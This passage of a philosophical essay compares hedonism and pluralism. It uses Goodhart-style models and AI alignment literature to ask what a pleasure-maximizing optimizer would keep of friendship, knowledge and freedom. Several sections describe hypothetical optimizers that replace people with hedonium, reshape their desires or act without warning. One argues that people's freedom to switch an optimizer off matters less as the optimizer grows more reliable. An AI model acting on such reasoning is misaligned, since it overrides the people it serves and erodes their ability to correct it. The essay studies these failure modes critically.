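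It would also be hard to tell whether an attempt had succeeded. Researchers trust a rat's lip-licking partly because babies and apes react the same way, which suggests a common origin. A computer doesn't share that origin, and a language model trained on human writing can describe delight whether or not it feels any. Even in people, Berridge and Kringelbach cite experiments in which pleasant stimuli too brief or mild to notice changed behaviour without producing any conscious pleasure. A machine could therefore have something that works like liking and feel nothing.

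Many AI systems learn from a number that programmers call a "reward". Berridge and Kringelbach divide reward in animals into liking, wanting and learning. The number most resembles learning, because it changes what the system does next. Increasing it therefore gives us no particular reason to think that it produces more pleasure.

It is also unclear how simple a mind could be and still feel pleasure. Some children born with almost no cortex, the brain's outer layer, smile and giggle when people play with them. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that deeper brain structures can produce many normal pleasure reactions. If these children feel the pleasure they seem to feel, pleasure may not require much intellect, which would make hedonium easier to build. But these structures are complicated, and on the attitudinal account even the simplest unit of hedonium has to be able to enjoy something.

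For a hedonist, a mistake about whether machines can feel pleasure could be the worst one possible. An optimizer that replaced Ruth and Tom with machines that felt nothing would have destroyed all the pleasure it was trying to increase. It could reduce the risk by using only living brain tissue, since we know that some of that can feel pleasure, but the tissue would not have to belong to a person who has friends.

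## Why does agreement weaken when one measure is pushed to its maximum?

Friendship, knowledge and freedom usually bring pleasure, so an agent that looks for one of these goods will tend to find the others. A very capable agent could weaken this link by searching through far more options than a person can consider, or by creating a new option, such as direct production of pleasure. With more search, the best option under hedonism differs from the best under pluralism, but each is still nearly as good under the other theory. A newly created option can be the best under one theory and have almost no value under the other.

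### Choosing from a million lives

Suppose an agent has to choose a life for Ruth from a list of N possible lives. A hedonist scores each life for pleasure, and a pluralist scores it for overall value, which includes pleasure. Assume that both scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is *r*, which is 1 if the scores always match and 0 if they are unrelated. We can then write the pluralist's score V in terms of the pleasure score P:

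V = *r*P + √(1 − *r*²) · E

E stands for everything that affects the pluralist's score but is unrelated to pleasure. If we pick the life with the highest P, E is still 0 on average. So the expected pluralist score of the most pleasant life is *r* times its expected pleasure score.

The highest of N scores rises slowly as N grows. The online essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts its expected value at 1.54 for ten draws and 6.45 for ten billion. For a million draws it is about 4.86. If *r* is 0.9, the most pleasant of a million lives has an expected pluralist score of about 4.38, compared with about 4.86 for the life the pluralist likes best. Only about six lives in a million score above 4.38, so a pluralist has little reason to object to the most pleasant one. Even if *r* were only 0.5, the most pleasant life would have an expected pluralist score of 2.43, which is better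 than 99 percent of the list.

The two advisers will probably still choose different lives. With *r* at 0.9, they pick the same one 86 percent of the time from a list of two, but only about half the time from a list of seventy. The essay overstates the problem when it calls a shared winner "near-impossible" among a million options at a correlation of 0.95, since the chance is still about one in five even at 0.9. But the chance does keep falling as the list grows. De Carvalho and Ramos (2012), in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, credit the underlying result to Masaaki Sibuya in 1960. For any correlation below 1, the chance that a life above a threshold on one score is also above it on the other shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Lysenko, Roy and Waeber simulated skewed relatives of the normal distribution and found that the chance can approach zero slowly.

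Lewis (2014) gives an intuitive explanation in *Why the tails come apart*. Very few lives have the highest pleasure scores, and many more have scores just below them. One of those many will probably score well enough on the other things the pluralist values to rank above the most pleasant life. This can happen even if pleasure matters a lot to the pluralist's score. With enough lives to compare, it would happen even if the correlation between pleasure and that score were 0.9999.

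### Alexander's transit map

Scott Alexander applies Lewis's idea to morality in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. A child might learn the word "happy" when her father points out a rich man with a loving family as happy and her mother points out a prisoner in constant pain as unhappy. These examples don't settle whether happiness is good feeling or satisfaction with life, because the rich man has both and the prisoner has neither. Two children could learn slightly different concepts of happiness and still agree about nearly everyone they meet.

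Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. He borrows Nassim Taleb's word "Mediocristan" for the familiar cases, where every moral system condemns stealing from the poor and approves of giving to charity. In the extreme cases, "Extremistan", the systems disagree. A utilitarian who follows the theory far enough should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer should spend eternity singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

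Alexander then doubts his comparison with grip and arm strength. The person with the strongest grip still has fairly strong arms, but the believer would see a universe of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination rather than a second choice. He therefore suggests a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains instead. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take any line because they all go to the same places. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

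His doubt is justified. In the selection model, a longer list makes the most pleasant life better by the pluralist's standard too, so searching further never produces a life a pluralist would find abominable. The train map fits the extreme cases better, but it does not explain why the lines separate where they do. One reader who replied to Alexander offered part of an explanation by suggesting that his extreme cases depend on technology. Until somebody invented a way to get pleasure without the other things people value, hardly anyone had to choose between them.

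### One more life on the list

Suppose an invention adds one more life to the million, in which a device stimulates Ruth's brain and she does nothing else. This life has a pleasure score of 50 and a pluralist score of 0, though many pluralists would score it lower. The correlation across the whole list barely changes, falling from 0.900 to 0.899. But the hedonist now chooses the device, and the pluralist score of the hedonist's choice drops from about 4.38 to 0. A researcher could not have predicted this drop from the correlation between pleasure and the other goods.

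*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper studies how companies train language models on scores that imperfectly reflect what people want. It treats the score as the true value plus an error that is independent of the true value, and examines what happens to the true value as an agent raises the minimum score it will accept.

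Whether choosing options with ever higher scores also raises true value depends on how common extreme errors in the scores are. If large errors are as rare as they are in a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are much more common, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected true value falls back to its average, the same as if the agent had chosen at random. This happens because enormous errors produce nearly all of the enormous scores.

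In Ruth's case, the score is pleasure and the true value is the pluralist's. The "error" is then pleasure that comes without anything else a pluralist values, though a hedonist would not call it an error. A warm bath or a nap provides some of this pleasure, but a better bath or nap can't provide a thousand times as much. Direct production might give this kind of pleasure a heavy tail. Whether it would is an empirical question about brains and machines. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two models that score chatbot answers and mostly found light ones, but we can't infer from those results how pleasure is distributed.

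These proofs require pleasure and the other goods to be independent, which they are not. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this requirement in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the kind of result when both the goal and the error have light tails, and they give an example of a heavy-tailed error in which optimizing too hard does damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the problem, where further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, where it becomes harmful. Producing pleasure directly could lead to the strong form because it uses resources that could have gone to friendship and knowledge.

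### Dividing a fixed budget

A small model shows how this competition for resources works. An agent has 2 units of resources to divide among friendship (*f*), knowledge (*k*) and direct production of pleasure (*d*). The total pleasure is

H = √*f* + √*k* + *a* · *d*

Friendship and knowledge have diminishing returns because of the square roots, so four times as much friendship produces only twice as much pleasure. Direct production has constant returns because the agent can always build another copy of the same device. The number *a* is the amount of pleasure that one unit of resources produces directly.

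The hedonist maximizes pleasure, *H*. The pluralist also values friendship, *f*, and knowledge, *k*, and maximizes the cube root of *H* · *f* · *k*. This pluralist wants a balance, because a world with almost none of one good can score badly even if it has a lot of the others.

The hedonist moves resources out of friendship as long as they produce more pleasure elsewhere. An extra unit of friendship adds 1/(2√*f*) to H, and an extra unit of direct production adds *a*. These are equal when *f* = 1/(4*a*²), and the same holds for knowledge. If *a* is 0.5 or less, friendship and knowledge are always at least as good a source of pleasure as direct production, so the hedonist, like the pluralist, spends 1 unit on each and nothing on direct production.

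| Pleasure per unit made directly (*a*) | Hedonist's *f* and *k* (each) | Pleasure in hedonist's world | Pluralist's *f* and *k* (each) | Pleasure in pluralist's world | Hedonist's world, scored by pluralist | Best possible pluralist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 5.2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.26 |
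| 5 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 0.10 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 100.0 | 0.68 | 33.6 | 0.01 | 2.50 |

Once *a* exceeds 0.5, the hedonist starts to give up friendship and knowledge. The pluralist doesn't use direct production until *a* passes 2.5, and never spends more than a third of the budget on it, however efficient it becomes. When *a* is 5, the hedonist's world has nearly three times as much pleasure as the pluralist's. The pluralist scores the hedonist's world at only 0.10, compared with a possible 1.34, or the 1.26 available before the device was invented. Alexander's first metaphor could not produce such a sharp split.

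The two worlds start to diverge at a definite point, then drift apart gradually as direct production becomes more efficient. At *a* = 0.6, the hedonist still spends 0.69 units each on friendship and knowledge.

Some details depend on the formula. The hedonist always keeps a little friendship only because the square root makes the first tiny amount an extremely efficient source of pleasure. If the curve started less steeply, friendship could fall to zero. If direct production had diminishing returns, contributing 5√*d* instead of 5*d*, the hedonist would spend about 0.07 units each on friendship and knowledge, which is seven times as much but still very little.

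Another reader of Alexander's essay proposed a compromise in which an agent rescales the rival measures so that they roughly agree in familiar cases, then chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose we set both scores to 1 for the world where *f* and *k* are 1. With *a* at 5, this rule chooses the same world the pluralist would, because pleasure rises there too and the pluralist's score is always the lower of the two. A hedonist would object that this gives up almost two-thirds of the available pleasure.

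### Abundance without a better device

The advisers can also disagree if the budget grows while the device stays the same. With *a* fixed at 0.1, direct production is a poor way to make pleasure, so the hedonist first spends everything on friendship and knowledge. Once each has 25 units, another unit of friendship adds only 0.1 to pleasure, the same as a unit spent on the device, and all resources beyond 50 go to the device. The pluralist keeps adding to friendship and knowledge until resources reach 1,250.

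This split is much milder than the one caused by a more efficient device. If resources grow from 50 to 500, the hedonist keeps all the existing friendship and knowledge but stops adding to them. The pluralist's score for this world rises from 18.4 to 32.5, though it could have reached 125.5. Ruth would keep her Thursdays with Tom while the agent used its new wealth for something else, whereas with a much more efficient device the agent would take those Thursdays away.

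### Pluralists who add and pluralists who multiply

The pluralist in the model multiplies the goods together, which makes each one indispensable. This resembles Moore's organic unities. But a pluralist can also add the goods, for example by maximizing H + √*f* + √*k*, which counts friendship and knowledge twice, once for the pleasure they bring and once for their own sake.

When *a* is 5, the adding pluralist devotes only 0.04 units each to friendship and knowledge. That is four times what the hedonist devotes to them, but the two worlds are almost the same. By the adding pluralist's standard, the hedonist's world scores 10.3 and the best possible world scores 10.4. The multiplying pluralist would score the adding pluralist's world only 0.25 out of 1.34, so the two pluralists disagree with each other far more than the adding pluralist disagrees with the hedonist.

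Giving friendship and knowledge more weight only delays this. If the adding pluralist multiplies the intrinsic value of both by 8, each gets about 0.81 units when *a* is 5. Keeping each at that amount when *a* is 50 would require a weight of 89. Multiplying the value of Mill's higher pleasures by a fixed number had the same drawback.

So someone who accepts that friendship has intrinsic value will reject the hedonist's world only if they also think that a huge amount of pleasure can't make up for losing nearly all friendship. Many people do seem to think this, but the multiplying formula is an extreme version of it. It implies that a world of happy, learned hermits is worth nothing. It also fails if there is more pain than pleasure, because H is then negative and adding friendship lowers the score. A more plausible pluralist view would probably fall somewhere between the two formulas, and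 how much it differed from hedonism would depend on its position between them.

### Leaving something off the list

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine whose goal includes only some of the attributes a person values, in a world with limited resources for producing them. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could give up a little more of an omitted attribute to get more of one in its goal.

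One of the paper's examples is a website that chooses what to show its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they set the system to maximize only the first two. The total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system keeps reducing variety and well-being. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

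The proof assumes that omitted attributes always compete with the ones on the list, but this isn't true for a hedonist in ordinary life. Friendship isn't on the hedonist's list of intrinsic goods, but losing it would reduce pleasure, which is. This is why the hedonist in the allocation model keeps all the friendship when *a* is 0.5, and when *a* is 5 cuts it only until further cuts would reduce pleasure. The ordinary agreement between hedonists and pluralists is therefore an exception to the theorem, and it lasts only while friendship remains a good enough means to pleasure.

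Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that losing an omitted attribute is not always a disaster. Their proof that the person ends up arbitrarily badly off requires two more conditions. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The adding pluralist's world fails the second condition because friendship can't fall below zero. Losing it removes only a small, fixed amount of what that pluralist values, and enough pleasure can outweigh that loss.

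They also suggest two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any improvement on its list is a real improvement. The hedonist in the abundance example already behaves this way, which is why the pluralist's score rose. In the example with 2 units and a better device, this rule would leave nothing to spend on direct production, because friendship and knowledge already use the whole budget. The second is for the person to keep revising the list as the world changes, which works only if the machine acts slowly enough and doesn't prevent the revisions.

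Valuing everything that people value is not enough either, if the trade-offs differ. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers the worlds where nobody can increase one valued attribute without reducing another. If people would consider any of these worlds terrible, then some machine that values all the same attributes as people, but trades them off differently, would aim for that world. For example, a machine that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction might serve as many meals as the budget allows and let satisfaction fall to nothing. Similarly, the pluralist who adds values together would choose a world that the pluralist who multiplies them considers terrible, even though both value pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

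Cross and colleagues also show that agreement about nearly every case does not guarantee agreement at the maximum. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches, and its scores match its operators' judgments for three of the four settings. But it gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes the trains crash. Cross and colleagues prove only that such measures exist, not that anyone is likely to adopt one, and they admit that some of their examples are unnatural. Hedonism's disagreement with pluralism is easier to take seriously because it follows from a simple principle that many people have found convincing.

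All these results assume that one measure is true and the other mistaken, so they don't establish which theory is right. A hedonist could say that the pluralist's measure is the mistaken one. In Sidgwick's view, people who value knowledge apart from its effect on anyone's happiness are treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can be disastrous. In its example, an agent can reach a large reward only occasionally and must go through an unpleasant step each time. If the agent's measure gives that step even a little value of its own, the agent may stay there forever, much as Mill's miser keeps his coins instead of spending them.

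Their theorem covers only this example, and it relies on the step being unpleasant and easy to stay in, and on the reward being hard to reach again. Friendship is not much like that, because people usually enjoy it while it lasts. When *a* is 5, the multiplying pluralist gives up almost two-thirds of the pleasure the hedonist could have produced, but still leaves Ruth with more pleasure than she had before the device.

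## What would a superhuman optimizer keep of friendship, knowledge and freedom?

The formula in the budget example guaranteed that the hedonist would always keep a little friendship, but real friendship may not work like that. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference page on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), suggests testing any claim that one good is a means to another by looking for a better means. An optimizer that can only make small changes to people's lives might give them more freedom, because a little more freedom usually makes a person a little happier. A powerful optimizer has many other ways to make people happy, and the best of them may not involve freedom. We can apply this test to each of the hedonist's reasons for valuing friendship, knowledge and freedom.

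### Friendship

An optimizer that can act on Ruth's brain can lift her mood and end her loneliness without Tom. Her enjoyment of his company and her delight at good news from his doctor are harder to replace, because both depend partly on her caring about him.

In ordinary life this protects friendship, since Ruth can't decide to care about someone just to feel that delight. But an optimizer could build a mind that already wants Tom to be well and believes he has just recovered. That mind would care about Tom for his own sake, as Ruth does, even if Tom did not exist.

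*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a 2022 post on the effective altruism website EA Forum, gives a similar example. A computer simulates the mental state of a man about to propose to his girlfriend, adds the experience of hearing her say yes, and runs the two on a loop. His joy comes from having loved her for years, but the simulation needs only a brain in the state those years would have produced. This takes much less computation than simulating the whole relationship every time.

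The post also argues that companionship takes extra resources. In the online game World of Warcraft, a hundred players who stay apart each need only a connection to the server, but when they gather in one place, the game also has to update each player about all the others, and it slows down. Friends similarly need resources to remember and understand each other. Suppose a solitary mind uses 100 units of resources and has 100 units of pleasure, and that having a friend requires another 20 units of resources. The optimizer will keep the friendship only if it adds more than 20 units of pleasure and nothing else would add as much with fewer resources.

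Real friends might sometimes be the most efficient way to produce pleasure. If Ruth's pleasure depends on conversation that surprises her, the optimizer needs something that can talk like Tom, and running it might take almost as many resources as running Tom himself. The optimizer would then produce more pleasure by letting Tom be conscious, so that he could enjoy the supper too. But this holds only while Ruth's pleasure requires a conversation, and the optimizer could skip the conversation and directly give her the warm feeling she has on the way home.

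### Knowledge

The optimizer will need physics, engineering and a detailed understanding of pleasure to run the machinery that produces it. It therefore has good reason to acquire knowledge and keep it, even though the minds that feel the pleasure don't need any.

Sidgwick observed that knowledge that seems useless often proves useful later, which would give the optimizer a reason to continue research for a while. With a galaxy to convert, even a small chance of a slightly better method could justify centuries of work. But in *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient and then spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found.

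Sidgwick also valued research because it trains habits of mind, which only the optimizer would need, and because it is an innocent pleasure. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them, which surprised Stock. If the pills were safe, a hedonist's only reason to prefer a real discovery would be its usefulness to other people.

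Yudkowsky too thinks a discovery must be enjoyed to have its full value, but he thinks it must also be genuine. This combination resembles one of Moore's organic unities. An optimizer that counts only the joy will provide it without the genuine discovery.

### Freedom

Mill trusted people to run their own lives partly because they know their own feelings best. If an optimizer could predict Ruth's moods better than she can, this part of his argument would favour letting the optimizer choose for her, though it might still need to monitor how she feels.

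Mill's other arguments for freedom give a hedonistic optimizer little reason to preserve it. If different people need different lives, the optimizer could design a life for each person, or alter people until the same life suited them all. People develop judgement by making choices, but that matters to a hedonist only if they will need judgement later. Society learns from people who try new ways of living, but the optimizer could run those experiments itself.

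People also enjoy choosing and dislike being ordered about. The optimizer could deal with this by shaping Ruth's desires so that she always wanted what it was about to do. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of arrangement because he cares whether people reach a good situation through their own efforts. He would think less of a future that was secretly controlled, even if nobody in it noticed.

A hedonist's strongest reason to value freedom is that the optimizer might be wrong about what pleasure is or which things can feel it. People who are free to object or switch the optimizer off might prevent a mistake that would destroy all pleasure. This reason weakens as the optimizer becomes more reliable. It also supports only the freedom to correct the optimizer, so people might keep that freedom and lose control over their daily lives.

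### Hedonium

EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word "hedonium", for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure, to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. "Utilitronium" can mean the same thing or, more broadly, matter arranged to produce whatever state a utilitarian thinks has ultimate value, such as satisfied preferences.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make hedonium. It could first turn matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and use it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out any faculty that pleasure doesn't require, which might include memory, perception and language. It could also simulate the minds in less detail, look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of the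 same machinery.

These shortcuts are risky because looking up an answer may not feel like anything. Bostrom's AI takes only shortcuts that preserve pleasure by its own definition. If that definition is wrong, the result could be worthless even to a hedonist.

Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* argues that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, seem committed to turning all accessible matter and energy, including humans and other animals, into utilitronium. Hedonism alone does not require this. A hedonist about welfare thinks that more pleasure makes a person's life go better for them, but can still object to replacing that person with something happier. The utilitarian conclusion also requires believing that the value of a world is the total pleasure in it, no matter who feels it.

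A hedonist who cares only about people who already exist can therefore avoid hedonium, but the suppers may still disappear. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider a machine that maximizes human pleasure. It could rewire people to get the greatest possible pleasure from one easily provided experience, such as lying still on the ground.

### What a pluralist would build

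A pluralist might want something like the "common-sense utopia" in *No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, August 2025). A hundred billion people live there at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Ruth and Tom would fit in easily. A pluralist optimizer might also produce some pleasure directly, but it would not give up friendship and knowledge to do so.

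Moorhouse and MacAskill say theories of well-being currently support similar ways of helping people. Money, health and education are useful according to all of them, and the other goods people say they want usually improve their experiences. They call this agreement contingent and expect it to fail once a civilization can design new kinds of beings. Someone who values autonomy and growth might think that a future full of blissful "happiness machines" had lost almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of friendship, achievement and understanding might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines.

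They use gambles to measure how much value a future loses. One future is worth half as much as another if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the better future and extinction. Suppose hedonium would contain 1,000 times as much pleasure as the common-sense utopia. A hedonist who adds up pleasure should prefer a 1 percent chance of hedonium and a 99 percent chance of extinction to a guaranteed utopia, because the gamble has 10 times the expected pleasure. A pluralist who considers hedonium worthless would prefer even a tiny chance of the utopia to guaranteed hedonium.

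The hedonist thinks the utopia is a very good world, since it is full of happy people, and considers it a near-total loss only compared with what the same resources could have produced. The pluralist may think there is nothing good in the hedonium, though a pluralist who just adds the goods together would prefer it if it contained enough pleasure.

Hedonists and pluralists might be able to share the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) describes a deal that gives the Milky Way to people who want a common-sense utopia and the other 20 billion or so accessible galaxies to total utilitarians, who would lose almost nothing. But the deal satisfies pluralists only if one galaxy gives them nearly everything they want and they don't mind what happens in the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible moral views are so easily satisfied.

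### The argument from AI alignment

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard, who suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then have human happiness as their basic goal. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would eventually cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, but Hibbard indignantly rejected this.

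Yudkowsky objects here that the machine would measure happiness badly, and a hedonist can agree. Muehlhauser and Helm make a different objection, which applies even if the machine measures pleasure perfectly. They imagine a genie that will permanently enforce any moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as stated. The genie can use methods that nobody expects, and common sense never stops it. If someone gives it hedonistic utilitarianism, it fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible.

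In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving out just one of the things people value can make the future almost worthless. A mind that lacked only boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care what they were about, would always feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries but has no feelings, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. A hedonist would agree with him that this future is worthless too.

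Arbital describes a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing virtual world. The programmer says relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the previous ones. A hedonist might have accepted the brain with the wire and seen no need for further corrections.

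The same page claims that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a machine with only 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95 percent of it. This is plausible if the missing part is the requirement that someone be conscious, but less obvious for other omissions. The researcher Katja Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong, so they are weak evidence that any small error would be a disaster.

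In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to machines, since people's values differ too. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of people living in experience machines. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, their ideal future would be as worthless to him as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups may think alike and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

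Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis, which nobody has defended, that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. He still thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that everybody's ideal future would be worthless to everybody else. He thinks much of the danger comes from imagining one agent, human or machine, with unlimited power. Ruth gets on well with her neighbours partly because she never has to find out what they would do with that kind of power.

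### What people value and what is valuable

Most of these arguments are about what people value. Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, for example, gives a two-step reply to anyone who says that people act only for pleasure, or that a superintelligent machine should maximize it. First, he asks whether they would let scientists connect them to a machine that gave them the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life, then send them into deep space where nobody could interfere. Most people say no.

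People can be wrong about what they want, so Muehlhauser's second step is to cite evidence that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. In one experiment, researchers gave rats intense doses of salt when their bodies were short of it for the first time. The rats' brains immediately showed signs of wanting the salt, even though the rats had never found so much of it pleasant before.

This is good evidence against psychological hedonism. It would also defeat the argument that machines should maximize pleasure because they should maximize whatever people desire, and people desire only pleasure. But one reader asked Muehlhauser who makes that argument, and whether it was meant to be the best one for hedonistic utilitarianism. Sidgwick, who granted that people want truth and freedom for their own sake, didn't rely on that argument.

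Yudkowsky writes mostly about his own values, which he says can't be reduced to happiness. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from people's dislike of pleasure-filled worlds that pleasure is not the only thing "we value". To show that hedonium would be a bad future, they also need a premise that connects what people value to what is valuable. That premise could be that the good is whatever people would want under ideal conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm end by recommending a theory of this kind, but it is a rival to hedonism and to any pluralism on which friendship would be good even if nobody wanted it.

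A hedonist who rejects that premise can still accept that the optimizer would destroy most of what people value and that nearly everybody would hate to see it happen. The hedonist denies only that the result would be bad. People deciding what to build may not need to settle this disagreement, because whichever theory is true, they could refuse to build a machine that almost everybody would oppose.

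### The view from inside

A hedonist can also point out that nothing in the hedonium would feel the horror that outsiders like Ruth feel at the idea of it. Yudkowsky calls such futures dull and boring, but boredom is an unpleasant feeling, so hedonium would not contain any. Only a spectator would find it boring, and there might not be one.

Being cut off from everyone else in a perfect virtual world seemed wrong to one reader of Muehlhauser's essay, even though he expected not to mind once he was in it, because he would neither feel nor believe that he was alone. A hedonist would tell him to trust his prediction of how he would feel and ignore his present discomfort.

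The hedonist still has to count the fear and grief of the people the optimizer replaces. But these might be brief, and the optimizer could prevent them by acting without warning, so they would weigh very little against billions of years of bliss.

The inhabitants' contentment is also weak evidence that their world is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could engineer themselves or their children to be highly satisfied with circumstances far worse than they might have had. Forethought's companion essay adds that people could design digital minds to enjoy servitude and never complain. If an optimizer can make the inhabitants content with anything, their contentment shows only that they feel good. That is enough for a hedonist, but a pluralist questions whether feeling good is all that matters.

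Bostrom's simplest minds also couldn't say that they preferred their lives to Ruth's. Without memory or language, they would have no opinion about their future. Sidgwick thought only the person having a feeling could judge how desirable it was, but a mind that can't make judgements can't confirm that it is better off.

### Hedonists who disagree

An optimizer also needs an exact target, and hedonists disagree about what it should be. A reader of the 2022 EA Forum post describes practising the jhanas, meditative states that include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure becomes boring, though no less intense, and the meditator is tempted to do something less pleasurable. If pleasure is a particular feeling, an optimizer should remove the boredom and keep the meditator in that state. But if an experience is pleasant only when the person likes it, the boredom may mean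 that the pleasure has already faded.

There is also no agreed unit of pleasure. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, says it is hard to assess claims about how much pleasure a joule of energy could produce until someone specifies the unit. One proposal is to count the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. An optimizer could then score very highly by building minds that can distinguish a million levels of pleasure between contentment and slightly greater contentment. Knutsson thinks some people would consider this cheating. He also notes that the largest total of pleasure need not include the most intense pleasure. An optimizer could concentrate the units in one ecstatic mind or spread them across many mildly happy ones.

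Even hedonists who agreed on a unit could want very different worlds. The 2022 post worries about a universe filled with copies of a butterfly's experience of sipping nectar from a marigold. A hedonist who replied to it expects pleasure to grow faster than the resources a mind uses, and therefore imagines interconnected minds having immensely rich experiences. Suppose a mind that uses *m* units of resources has *m*ᵏ units of pleasure. An optimizer with *R* units of resources can build *R*/*m* such minds, so:

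total pleasure = (*R*/*m*) · *m*ᵏ = *R* · *m*ᵏ⁻¹

The optimizer should build a single vast mind if *k* is greater than 1, and the smallest minds that can feel anything if *k* is less than 1. Suppose it has a million units of resources and the smallest possible mind uses one. A million tiny minds would have a million units of pleasure, whatever *k* is. One mind using all the resources would have about 4 million if *k* is 1.1, but only about 250,000 if *k* is 0.9. In either case, an optimizer that was wrong about whether *k* is above or below 1 would lose about three-quarters of the available pleasure. With a trillion units of resources, it would lose about 94 percent.

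Even if research reveals the value of *k*, it may not settle what counts as pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions an Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that view is right, a calm and comfortable mind already has all the pleasure it can have, and effort spent making hedonium ecstatic is wasted.

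Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into groups that want "hedonium-1", "hedonium-2" and so on, each of which sees the others' hedonium as little better than paperclips. Forethought's companion essay argues that even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect them to agree if there are no objective facts about which experiences are best. A hedonist who believes such facts exist can hope to discover them, but might lose almost everything by acting too early.

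This gives hedonists a reason to wait. The hedonist who imagined interconnected minds would think for a long time before turning the universe into any kind of hedonium, and people like Ruth and Tom could continue their ordinary lives in the meantime. That hedonist also would not impose a future that other people rejected.

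## What do people choose when offered pleasure without the other goods?

A hedonist who would not impose hedonium on unwilling people needs some idea of what people would reject. Nobody can offer people hedonium, so philosophers have asked about an imaginary device instead.

### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses two years of experiences at a time, drawing on a large library of other people's, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, she doesn't know she is there. Everybody else can plug in too, so she needn't stay out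 to look after them, and Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines. He then asks readers whether they would plug in.

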